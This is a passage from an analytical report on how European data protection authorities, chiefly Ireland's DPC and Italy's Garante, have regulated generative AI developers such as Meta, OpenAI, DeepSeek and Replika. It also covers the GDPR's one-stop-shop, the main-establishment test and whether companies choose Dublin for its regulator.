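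The DPC did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes. Someone with a Gmail or Outlook account therefore can't tell from the announcement whether their provider had such a plan or has made such a promise. The DPC says it will make sure the companies keep their promises, but if one of them didn't, its users and the people they correspond with could not easily know that it had made one.

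### What legal force the changes have

A recommendation does not bind a company, and ignoring one is not itself a breach of the GDPR. The DPC could, however, follow up with a binding order. It could also have issued a formal warning before launch, but it mentions none in its published accounts of Meta's, LinkedIn's and OpenAI's plans. X's 2024 undertaking is firmer, because X gave it to settle a court case and breaking an undertaking to a court can be contempt.

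An engagement doesn't clear the company either. The DPC wrote of both Meta and LinkedIn that it "has not approved or found compliant" their use of personal data for training. The news service Agence Europe reported the DPC's May 2025 statement on Meta under the headline *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*, but legally the DPC had only decided not to stop Meta for the time being. It can still open an inquiry, users can complain, and a court could hold that the training was unlawful from the start.

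Companies therefore get less certainty from months of meetings than they might want. But making the changes a regulator requests may protect them more in practice than in law, because the regulator would probably find it awkward to impose a large fine for the same processing later.

The other national authorities also lose the chance to object formally when an engagement ends in recommendations, because they can object only to a draft decision. The DPC asked them for comments on Meta's plan and shared a report it had required Meta to write on a separate project, which uses facial recognition to detect scam advertisements featuring celebrities. But an authority that thought the DPC had asked too little of Meta had no draft decision to object to.

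One clear legal advantage of the informal route is that a company has nothing to appeal against. In April 2025, the DPC ordered TikTok to make its data transfers to China lawful or suspend them. TikTok went to the High Court, which put the orders on hold that November, subject to conditions, and the DPC appealed. LinkedIn's smaller dataset, by contrast, was in place by the time training began.

### The dispute over the DPC's approach

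Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argues that the DPC has avoided the main question, which is whether X was allowed to train on the posts at all. After the first hearing in the X case, noyb filed nine complaints against the company. Schrems said the DPC had been concerned with safeguards and X's lack of cooperation, and Neowin quotes him as saying that it "seems to take action around the edges". He had to rely on what lawyers said aloud in court because the documents were not public.

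On the day the X case ended in September 2024, the DPC asked the Board for its opinion on AI models, including how authorities should assess the legal basis that a developer claims. Sunderland said he hoped the result would allow consistent regulation across Europe and help with complaints the DPC had already received about several companies. The request was reasonable at the time, because an Irish ruling might have failed at the first objection.

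That argument is less convincing now that the Board has supplied its criteria. The DPC has since allowed two very large training projects to proceed without announcing whether either meets those criteria. Schrems's criticism therefore still holds for training on public posts, but no longer for private messages.

The DPC's broader defence is that prevention works better than punishment. This is a strong argument, particularly for AI, because once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing that data's influence is difficult and ordering the company to delete the model is drastic. A fine six years later would not take anyone's posts out of Meta's model. A pause before training starts avoids the problem, and in June 2024 Meta agreed to one at the DPC's request.

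Critics from the other direction object to the delay itself. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that attributes later launches of language models in Europe to these rules. The DPC replied to this kind of criticism in its award entry, complaining that people often wrongly accuse data protection of stifling innovation. Meta's eleven-month delay seems to have done its users little harm, because most of them had not asked for what the company planned to do. Postponing a chatbot more clearly harms people who wanted to use it.

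Secrecy is the more serious weakness. The DPC publishes summaries, and its annual report for 2025 describes only five AI engagements with online companies in any detail. The companies' risk assessments largely stay between them and the regulator. Almost all the evidence that supervision works therefore comes from the DPC, which has an interest in presenting it well. In the award entry, the DPC wrote that its methods had included "obtaining court orders to cease processing relating to AI". Its announcements about X describe an undertaking that the company agreed to, but mention no court order.

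People who think the DPC asked for too little have few ways to contest it. They can complain about the company or sue it, but to challenge the DPC they would first have to find out what it had asked for and why it didn't ask for more. Such cases are hard to win even when there is a published decision to challenge. In 2023 noyb asked the High Court to review the DPC's alleged failure to investigate further issues in three complaints, about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC had already ruled against all three services, and it opposed the case on every ground. In January 2025 noyb withdrew the case and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs.

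The DPC could address some of this by publishing its recommendations, with trade secrets removed, and naming the companies that make commitments. It might reply that companies would then bring it their plans later or not at all. That risk is real, because the method depends on companies coming forward before they start. LinkedIn did so, which gave the DPC eight months to work on its plan. In both of X's cases, the DPC secured a suspension only after X had used the data.

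## What happens when an AI company has no lead authority?

The DPC could negotiate with Meta, X and LinkedIn on Europe's behalf because all three run their European business from Ireland. Other AI companies have launched in Europe without an office there. The GDPR still applies to them, because Article 3(2) covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. But a company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and Article 55 lets every national authority use its full powers on its own territory.

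None of the 30 authorities has to send the others a draft decision or wait for objections. But each authority's order covers only its own country, so a chatbot that Italy has blocked can keep operating in France.

Article 27 requires most of these companies to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators and members of the public can contact. A representative doesn't count as an establishment, so a company that appoints one in Vienna doesn't gain the Austrian authority as its lead, and the other authorities can still act alone.

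### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

The leak prompted the order, but the Garante's objections were much broader. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), it objected that OpenAI did not tell people enough about what it did with their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about them and did not properly check users' ages. The first three objections would apply to almost any language model of the time.

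OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it cut off access there. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

To restore ChatGPT in Italy, OpenAI published an explanation, for users and non-users, of how it trained its models. It gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and let users keep their conversations out of training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the information.

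A single national regulator had obtained all this in four weeks, and people outside Italy could use the objection form too. But OpenAI kept the model, and the Garante did not make the company retrain it or remove anything it had already learned from Italians' data. The Garante left the question of whether the training had been lawful to its investigation.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

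The Garante finished that investigation on 2 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes the €15 million penalty as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open with users. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. It ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

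OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. It appealed on ten grounds, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The appeal had already put the campaign order on hold. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both.

PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, published on 28 May. The judge, Damiana Colla, examined only one of the ten grounds, whether the Garante still had the power to decide. The DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, when it recognised the company's new Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante had formally notified OpenAI of the charges three weeks before that date and decided on them almost nine months after it.

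The court relied on a 2019 Board opinion, which says that when a company moves during a case, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante argued that this rule covers only continuing infringements, and that it could still punish those that had ended before OpenAI set up in Ireland. Colla rejected this distinction because a court would have to examine what the company had done, and when, before it could decide which regulator should handle the case. She also noted that other authorities with open investigations into OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

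That reasoning gives companies and regulators a clear test, but it also means that an authority can nearly finish a case and then lose jurisdiction because the company has opened an office elsewhere. Setting the cut-off at the formal charges would have been equally clear and would have protected the Garante's work, but the Board had not done so.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. That question now falls to the DPC, at least in principle. The day after the ruling, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) wrongly described it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The annulment did not affect the emergency order of March 2023. OpenAI had no lead authority on that date, so any authority in Europe could have issued such an order.

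### Replika and Character.AI

The Garante had used the same approach on a smaller company, Luka, two months before it blocked ChatGPT. Luka is based in San Francisco and develops Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the danger to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The app did not check ages and could give minors sexually inappropriate replies.

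In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the block Luka had identified no legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of keeping out the minors it claimed to exclude. It also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind the app.

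PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls the OpenAI penalty the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch, but this overlooks the Replika fine. OpenAI's successful argument against its fine depends on a company acquiring a lead authority before the decision, so it would not help a company that never had an establishment in the EU.

A third fine followed in July 2026, when the Garante ordered Character Technologies to pay only €158,000. The American company runs Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. The Italian news agency Radiocor reported that the company had been late to appoint its EU representative and to assess the risks to users, and that the Garante had found fault with its privacy notices, age checks and protection of minors.

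In these cases, the Garante used privacy law to deal with something close to product safety. A companion chatbot that talks to a child about sex would be a problem even if it stored no data. The Garante could act because the app had to process the child's data to hold such a conversation.

### The DeepSeek block

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became a test of what happens when many authorities take up the same case. Its chatbot app reached the top of the download charts in late January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it had trained its model on text scraped from the web.

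DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. But people in Italy could still use the website, and those who had already registered still had access. On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It criticised DeepSeek's privacy policy for being available only in English and for not giving a legal basis for each use of data. It also objected to the storage of data in China without the security that the GDPR requires.

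Elsewhere in Europe the response was milder. Christakis and Raj found that authorities in twelve other EU countries had either looked into DeepSeek or received complaints about it, but they describe no bans there. The French authority said it would question the company. The Polish authority recommended "extreme caution". The Dutch authority warned people that if they uploaded someone else's details, these could end up in China without that person's knowledge. Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate also urged people to think before entering sensitive data, in *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*.

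Such warnings take a regulator little effort and can go out within days, but they leave users to protect themselves. They don't help people whose details a friend or employer has pasted into the chatbot.

The Greek authority pursued a narrower issue, DeepSeek's failure to appoint an EU representative, and issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025. A week later DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the following day.

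In May 2025 Berlin's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or bring the practice into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The two companies had to review the report but did not have to agree with it, and they left the app in place.

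They had some reason to hesitate. The Berlin authority accused DeepSeek of breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data outside the EU. Christakis and Raj point out that, under the Board's own guidelines, these rules do not apply when a company abroad collects data directly from users. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that DeepSeek does collect data directly, since what users type goes straight to servers in China without passing through any European company. The Garante had based its objection on the GDPR's security rules, which do apply. DeepSeek may well have broken the law on either view, but the two regulators had given the public different reasons. A lead authority would have had to settle on one legal theory and show it to the other authorities before issuing a decision.

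By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had added a section for Europeans to its privacy policy, where it gave its legal bases for processing data, admitted that it stored data in China and named its representative. It still offered them no clear way to keep their conversations out of training, beyond a general right to object. The Italian ban remained in force in January 2026.

Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's low share of Western markets to regulatory friction. That is plausible, but many governments had also barred the app from official devices on security grounds, and the two effects are hard to separate. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own servers, and an order against DeepSeek doesn't bind those companies.

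### Why the Irish regulator lists DeepSeek

In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission listed DeepSeek among the companies whose AI it had supervised. Most of the others have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek does too.

DeepSeek appears to have no lead authority in the EU. On 29 January 2025 the DPC wrote to ask how it processed the data of people in Ireland, as an ordinary national authority would. Humphries reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had not designated Ireland as its EU headquarters. DeepSeek's privacy policy of 10 February 2026 still named its company in Hangzhou, China, as the controller (DeepSeek, 2026).

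The Data Protection Commission (DPC) counts any monitoring of compliance outside complaints and inquiries as supervision, so that January 2025 letter would count. The DPC also says it is the lead authority for "many" leading technology companies, so it may not lead for every company on the list. DeepSeek is most probably on the list because of the letter and any exchanges that followed, and the DPC was probably acting only for people in Ireland.

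Even the letter's tone is uncertain. The Journal's *How worried should we be about AI chatbots using our data?* called it a warning letter that voiced concerns, whereas the DPC described it only as a request for information. As of January 2026, Christakis and Raj could find no public information about its outcome. The DPC may have obtained changes from DeepSeek in private, but there is no sign of them in the DPC's announcement.

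### The Board's taskforce

The authorities saw early on that 30 separate investigations of one chatbot would be wasteful and might contradict each other. In April 2023, two weeks after the Italian ban, the Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce where they could share information and coordinate their work.

Members of the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce drew up a common questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. They published their preliminary views in May 2024. They divided ChatGPT's processing into stages, from collecting the training text to reusing people's conversations, so that an authority could assess the legal basis of each. They held that OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to users, for example by making them liable for the personal data they typed in. They also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking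 a rule. That mattered most for accuracy, because OpenAI had told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it could not correct its model.

By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had a lead authority and the taskforce had lost most of its original purpose. In February 2025, prompted by DeepSeek, the Board widened the taskforce's remit to cover AI enforcement in general, above all against companies without an EU establishment. It also called for a "quick response team" for urgent cases.

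The taskforce is a weak substitute for a lead authority. It can help regulators ask the same questions, but it cannot investigate a company, adopt a decision or stop a member from acting independently. The Garante blocked DeepSeek almost two weeks before the Board met to discuss it. Four months after that meeting, the Berlin authority tried to act through the app stores, in coordination with other German authorities.

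### Korea and Brazil

Two countries outside the EU are a useful check because their regulators dealt with the same companies at about the same time and had no other authorities to consult.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian ban. It found that DeepSeek had been sending the full text of users' prompts to a company in the ByteDance group, which owns TikTok, without telling users or asking for their consent. At the regulator's request, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February, though existing users could keep using it.

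DeepSeek then fixed most of the problems during the inspection. It let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, added an age check, published its privacy policy in Korean and stopped transferring prompts. On 24 April the regulator published its findings and told the company to delete the data it had already sent. DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations, which made them binding under Korean law, and returned to the app stores on 28 April. The regulator planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

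Within ten weeks, Korea had obtained an opt-out from training that Europeans still lacked at the end of the year. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. The second reason seems stronger to me.

DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans for the Italian market, so a ban in Italy was a small threat, but in Korea it wanted its app back in the app stores.

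Brazil's case involving Meta closely resembles the Irish one. In June 2024, the same month Meta paused its European plan at the DPC's request, its new privacy policy took effect in Brazil and let it train AI on public posts there. On 2 July the Brazilian data protection authority ordered Meta to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about €8,000) for each day it failed to comply. The authority objected to the legal basis, the poor information given to users, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data.

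Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil and negotiated. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban in return for Meta's plan to notify users, simplify its objection form, open the form to non-users and exclude the data of under-18s. The European pause lasted eleven months and the Brazilian ban two, but the results were similar. Users got clearer notices and an easier way to object, and Meta could still train on adults' public posts. Europe took longer partly because the process there included obtaining the Board's opinion and other authorities' comments, which Brazil did not need.

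### How these cases compare with the Irish ones

Authorities acting alone have been quick to take first measures. The Garante blocked DeepSeek two days after first writing to it. But Andrews notes in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that regulators took nearly a month to take note of DeepSeek's latest chatbot, and ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy blocked it. The DPC, by contrast, got Meta to pause its training plan before any training began.

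The Garante also acted more publicly than the DPC. It announced its bans and gave its reasons, so OpenAI's competitors could see what it expected of them. The DPC's requests are easier to misreport. Euronews (2025), for example, wrote that the DPC had "ordered" Meta to halt its AI tool, when it had asked Meta to do so. The Garante's openness had limits, though, since it removed the OpenAI decision from its website after the court suspended it.

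The Italian authority's measures were also harsher. It shut down services and fined their developers, while the DPC mostly secured changes to notices, settings and training data. But the Italian fines were small compared with the €310 million that the DPC imposed on LinkedIn over advertising. The changes the DPC secured also generally applied across Europe, while an Italian ban protects only people in Italy.

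The lack of a lead authority harms consistency most. In 2025, Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek, Lithuania's issued a warning about the same service, and Ireland's sent a letter that, as far as outsiders could tell, went unanswered. Differences in national law can't explain this, because all three regulators were applying the GDPR.

Neither approach has a strong record in court. The Garante lost its largest fine for generative AI without a ruling on the merits. By June 2026, the DPC was also reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers to China after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). Most of the measures that lasted were ones that companies accepted without a judgment, such as OpenAI's changes in April 2023 and Meta's in 2025.

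These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and Italy's Garante imposed almost all the bans and fines among them. About thirty authorities could have blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, but only the Garante did. The contrast may therefore be due as much to differences between the Garante and Ireland's DPC as to the presence of a lead authority. The companies also differ. Luka and DeepSeek had little to lose in Europe, while Meta and LinkedIn have large businesses there and long experience of dealing with the DPC.

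OpenAI comes closest to a fair test of what a lead authority changes, because it has been regulated both with and without one. Before it had a lead authority, it lost access to the Italian market for four weeks and had to give people a way to object to training. After the DPC took that role, OpenAI showed it a new agent before launch and rewrote a help page. But in 2023 OpenAI had released a chatbot with no age check and little explanation of its training, and by 2025 it had fixed much of what the Garante had complained about. It therefore had less left to correct, which may partly explain the gentler treatment.

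## Do AI companies choose their headquarters for the regulator?

When OpenAI gave an Irish company responsibility for its European users' data, it began answering mainly to the DPC instead of to every authority in Europe. Any developer that can afford a European office could try the same in the country of its choice. To limit this, the GDPR ties the lead authority to the place where a company actually makes its decisions about data.

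### What a company must prove

In October 2023 France's authority, the CNIL, asked the European Data Protection Board whether a European head office is enough to give a company a lead authority. The Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) says it is not. The head office must also decide why and how the company processes the data, and have the power to have those decisions carried out. If executives in California make the decisions, the company has no main establishment for that processing and any national authority can act against it.

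The Board relied partly on the history of the law. The Commission's 2012 proposal would have let a company have a main establishment in the EU even if it made its decisions about data elsewhere, but lawmakers deleted that passage. The Board also reasoned that a lead authority should be close to the people who can answer its questions and carry out its orders; an order is much less effective if it goes to an office that can only forward it to San Francisco.

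The company has to prove its claim, for example with its internal records of how it uses data. The authorities can ask for more evidence and reject the claim. If they cannot agree among themselves, they can refer the question to the Board.

Suppose a Californian chatbot developer has offices in Dublin and Paris. Its Dublin managers decide whether to train on European users' conversations, how long to keep them and whether a new feature can launch in Europe. Meeting minutes record that they once refused a launch and the engineers in California complied. This company passes the test, so the DPC is its lead authority, even if all its servers are in the United States.

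Suppose the Dublin office consists of two directors, a lawyer and an email address for privacy questions. The product team in California decides to train on the conversations, and the Dublin office signs the paperwork a week later. The developer fails the test, even though its privacy policy names the Dublin company as controller. The DPC, the CNIL and the other 28 authorities can then each open a case.

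Most real companies are probably somewhere in between. For a frontier developer, decisions about training may be the hardest to place in Dublin. The test applies to each kind of processing separately, so a developer could have a lead authority for its users' accounts but none for training on scraped web pages, if its American staff alone decide what to scrape. That would bring back the parallel cases the one-stop-shop exists to avoid. Privacy World's *EDPB versus Ireland* (2024) asked whether the opinion would end the one-stop-shop. It has not done so yet. Rijo counts 414 new cross-border cases in the Board's register in 2025.

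However, the opinion covers only companies with offices in several EU countries, not those with an office in just one. Under Article 56, the authority of a company's "main or single establishment" takes the lead, and an establishment only needs to carry on a real activity through stable arrangements. A developer with one modest office may therefore get a lead authority more easily than a developer with offices in several countries.

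### Google and TikTok

A large European office does not guarantee that a company will have a lead authority. Google had run its European business from Dublin for years when noyb and La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL in May 2018 about how it obtained consent for personalised advertising. The CNIL found that Google's Irish company could not make decisions about the processing, which concerned Android phones and the creation of Google accounts. Google therefore had no lead authority for it. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL fined the American parent €50 million, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

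The day after the CNIL fined Google, on 22 January 2019, the company made its Irish subsidiary the controller for European users. It had announced the change weeks earlier, so the fine did not cause it. The change came too late to affect the fine, which was upheld.

The Dutch authority began investigating TikTok's handling of children's data in the spring of 2020. That July, while the case was still open, TikTok gave its Irish company responsibility for European users. The Dutch authority kept the part of the case about a privacy statement that Dutch children could read only in English, because that infringement had already ended. It fined TikTok €750,000 for this in 2021 and left the rest of the case to the Irish DPC.

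The DPC was hardly more lenient than the Dutch authority. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million over children's data, 460 times the Dutch fine. However, the DPC's inquiry covered only the last five months of 2020, after the Irish company had taken over.

### OpenAI's move to Dublin

OpenAI incorporated its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT leak and six days before the Italian ban. The company had no formal role in European users' data until 15 February 2024, when new terms took effect and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* (2024) reported that OpenAI had emailed users about the change at the end of 2023.

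Some observers doubted that the office was substantial. Techzine's *OpenAI's new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* found only five job openings there. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI would keep sending most user data to San Francisco for processing. Neither fact is conclusive, because the test depends on who makes the decisions, and a small team can make decisions about servers on another continent. But both facts suggest that someone should have checked who was making them.

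The Board had adopted its strict opinion two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI's office. When the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled Italy's fine, it called the Irish company a "single establishment", a category the opinion does not address. The judge relied on the DPC's recognition and did not examine who at OpenAI made the decisions about ChatGPT.

Because of the move, cases from across Europe went to Dublin. In October 2023, for example, someone complained about OpenAI to the Dutch authority, which sent the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 2 April 2024. The Irish authority issued its decision on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the complaint, under the Board's guidelines on amicable settlements (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

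In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. According to noyb's timeline of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority tried to broker a settlement in May and said it would send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop.

Investigations into ChatGPT had also begun in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. The Cross-Border Data Forum found in March 2026 that none of them had led to a published final decision about the launch period, and suggested that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen some of them. Its author recalled an official from another authority saying, soon after the Italian fine, that their decision on OpenAI was ready to publish, but it never appeared.

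### Can a company escape by moving late?

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that there may now be no authority with the power to punish in some of these cases. The Rome court held that Italy had lost the power to punish OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023, but did not show that Ireland had gained it. An authority becomes the lead because a company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none at the time. Christakis and Monga doubt that the DPC could punish infringements that ended before OpenAI opened its Irish office.

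They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities have been investigating. If DeepSeek opened a European office and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine and every other pending case would fail. PPC Land says any foreign developer could do the same by launching without an office, putting up with the early orders, and setting up in a favourable country before anyone reaches a final decision.

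The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) lets the new lead authority use the evidence already gathered, and the Board did not seem to expect a gap when the lead changes. The argument in Rome over infringements that had ended was about how to read the opinion's remark that the questions "mainly" concern continuing ones. The court's view that the opinion covers both kinds fits that wording, but the opinion doesn't explain how a regulator can punish conduct from before it had any connection with the company. The dates of the DPC's TikTok inquiry are at least consistent with the worry raised by Christakis and Monga, who want the Court of Justice to settle the question.

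Moving headquarters late would be a risky strategy for a developer, because any national authority could block its product in the meantime, as Italy's did. Authorities can also guard against this by deciding faster. The Garante issued its fine 19 months after its emergency order. If it had taken ten months, the court could not have annulled the fine on this ground.

### Where the main developers are established

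Six of the eight developers below have their European base in Ireland. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) names its Irish company as the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, stored a copy with the same clause in July 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to heise online's *Ireland*. xAI, which develops Grok, merged with X in 2025.

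| Developer | European base | Lead authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Ireland Limited, Dublin | DPC | Privacy policy; DPC's recognition in February 2024 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Probably the DPC | Privacy policy of May 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas |
| Google | Ireland | DPC | Location of EU headquarters |
| Meta | Ireland | DPC | Location of EU headquarters; DPC's work on its AI training |
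| Microsoft | Ireland | DPC | Location of EU headquarters; earlier DPC decision |
| xAI | X Internet Unlimited Company, Ireland, for posts on X | DPC for posts on X; less clear for the separate Grok app | DPC's inquiry into training on X users' data |
| Mistral | Paris | Presumably the CNIL | Location of head office |
| DeepSeek | None | None | Privacy policy of February 2026, which names a company in Hangzhou |

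The entries for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are based on where each company has its headquarters rather than on its privacy policy. This is weaker evidence because the Board treats a regional headquarters only as a starting point. Even a privacy policy shows only which company claims to decide.

Anthropic's position is the least settled in the Irish group. The DPC's published list of companies whose AI it has supervised does not name Anthropic, though the list ends with "and others". A separate Anthropic privacy notice, apparently for staff or job applicants, lists group companies in Ireland, France and Germany, so Anthropic would have to pass the full test for companies with several offices. It also names the American parent as controller, so Anthropic may have a lead authority for its users' data but none for its applicants' data.

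### Is this forum shopping?

Forum shopping means choosing a court or regulator because it is likely to be favourable. The Board says that the GDPR doesn't permit it, and that a change of main establishment must be real and lasting. But the test depends on where a company makes its decisions, whatever its reasons for putting the decision-makers there. A company that moves its privacy managers to Dublin because it expects an easy regulator still passes, provided they actually make the decisions there.

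PPC Land argues that Ireland's position results from "deliberate corporate structuring", citing the four days between the ChatGPT leak and the creation of OpenAI's Irish company. The Rome court made no finding on intent. The incorporation is poor evidence of intent, because four days is very little time to plan a European base and the Italian ban had not yet happened. The decision to make that company the controller is better evidence, because OpenAI made it after months of investigations in several countries. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the decision as an attempt to come under the DPC's supervision.

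Any company would rather deal with one regulator than with 30, and the GDPR lets every company that sets up in the EU do so. OpenAI would also have had a single lead regulator in Paris, Berlin or Rome. Critics who accuse it of forum shopping therefore have to explain why it chose Dublin over those cities, and there are several possible reasons unrelated to the Irish regulator.

Tax is one reason companies put their European headquarters in Ireland. heise online gives it as the main reason that Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok are there, while CPO Magazine credits both tax and the DPC's reputation for low penalties and slow investigations. Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5% for two decades and has charged large groups 15% since 2024. English is also the working language, and a newcomer can hire people who have already run European operations for Google or Meta. Those people and their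 lawyers know the DPC, so the regulator is part of the attraction even for a company that doesn't expect leniency.

The dates when the older companies arrived in Ireland are strong evidence against the simple claim that they went there for the regulator. Microsoft opened in Ireland in 1985, Google chose Dublin in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008. None of them can have come for the one-stop-shop, which the Commission did not propose until 2012. They could still choose later to make their data decisions in Ireland, as Google did in 2019.

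The claim is more plausible for TikTok, OpenAI and Anthropic, which set up in Dublin after the rules were known. Low tax on profits is also a weaker explanation for a young AI company that has no profits, unless it is planning well ahead. But staff and lawyers were already in Dublin by then, and a company could have moved there for them without considering the regulator.

The locations of Amazon and big drug companies suggest that tax can attract a multinational to a country even when the privacy regulator does not. Amazon runs its European retail business from Luxembourg, which, like Ireland, is small and known for low taxes. Luxembourg's privacy regulator is therefore its lead authority, and in 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, then by far the largest fine under the GDPR. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not assessed whether Amazon was at fault, though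 the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. Big drug companies have also clustered in Ireland, and the DPC is very unlikely to have attracted them.

Some accounts attribute companies' choice of headquarters to the regulator or to tax, but none measures how much either matters. Economists have generally found that lower company taxes attract foreign investment, but the effect of a privacy regulator is much harder to isolate, because a company that chooses Ireland gets its tax rate, language and regulator together.

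The most direct evidence for separating these explanations would be a company's own documents comparing possible locations, which might come out in a court case. If a company kept its European head office in, say, Amsterdam but moved only its data decisions to Dublin, that would suggest it was choosing the regulator, since the move would bring little tax benefit. Researchers could also check whether newcomers' interest in Ireland fell after the tax rate rose in 2024, or after the DPC's largest fines. Meta and TikTok both stayed after very large fines, which suggests that they were not there only for a soft regulator, although moving thousands of staff would also be expensive.

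On present evidence, tax and existing offices probably explain why the older companies are in Dublin, and OpenAI's wish for a single regulator explains much of what it did. A preference for the DPC in particular may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it decided any company's choice.

### Ireland's reasons to be lenient

Even if companies chose Ireland for other reasons, Ireland may have an interest in keeping them happy. It gets the jobs and the tax, while the harm from weak enforcement falls mostly on people elsewhere. The DPC's largest cases affect users across the EU, which has 450 million inhabitants. Ireland has about 5.4 million, so about one in 80 of the people the DPC protects lives in the country that funds it. The Irish government appoints the commissioners and sets the DPC's budget, which was €29.12 million in 2025.

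The standard defence of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) against charges of leniency is that it is independent. The GDPR forbids governments from instructing it, and other data protection authorities can object to its draft decisions. The DPC also points to the €4.04 billion in fines it has issued since 2018. A regulator trying to protect its country's employers would be unlikely to fine them on that scale. Leniency also costs the Irish state money, because the state receives the fines that courts confirm.

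The total is less informative than it looks. The DPC handles the largest companies, and the GDPR's ceilings rise with turnover, so even a fairly mild regulator in its position would impose large fines. A few cases also dominate the figures. In 2025 the DPC imposed €530.8 million in fines, €530 million of it on TikTok. None of its large fines up to then was for training a generative model. The courts have so far confirmed very little of the total for collection.

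### The dispute over Niamh Sweeney

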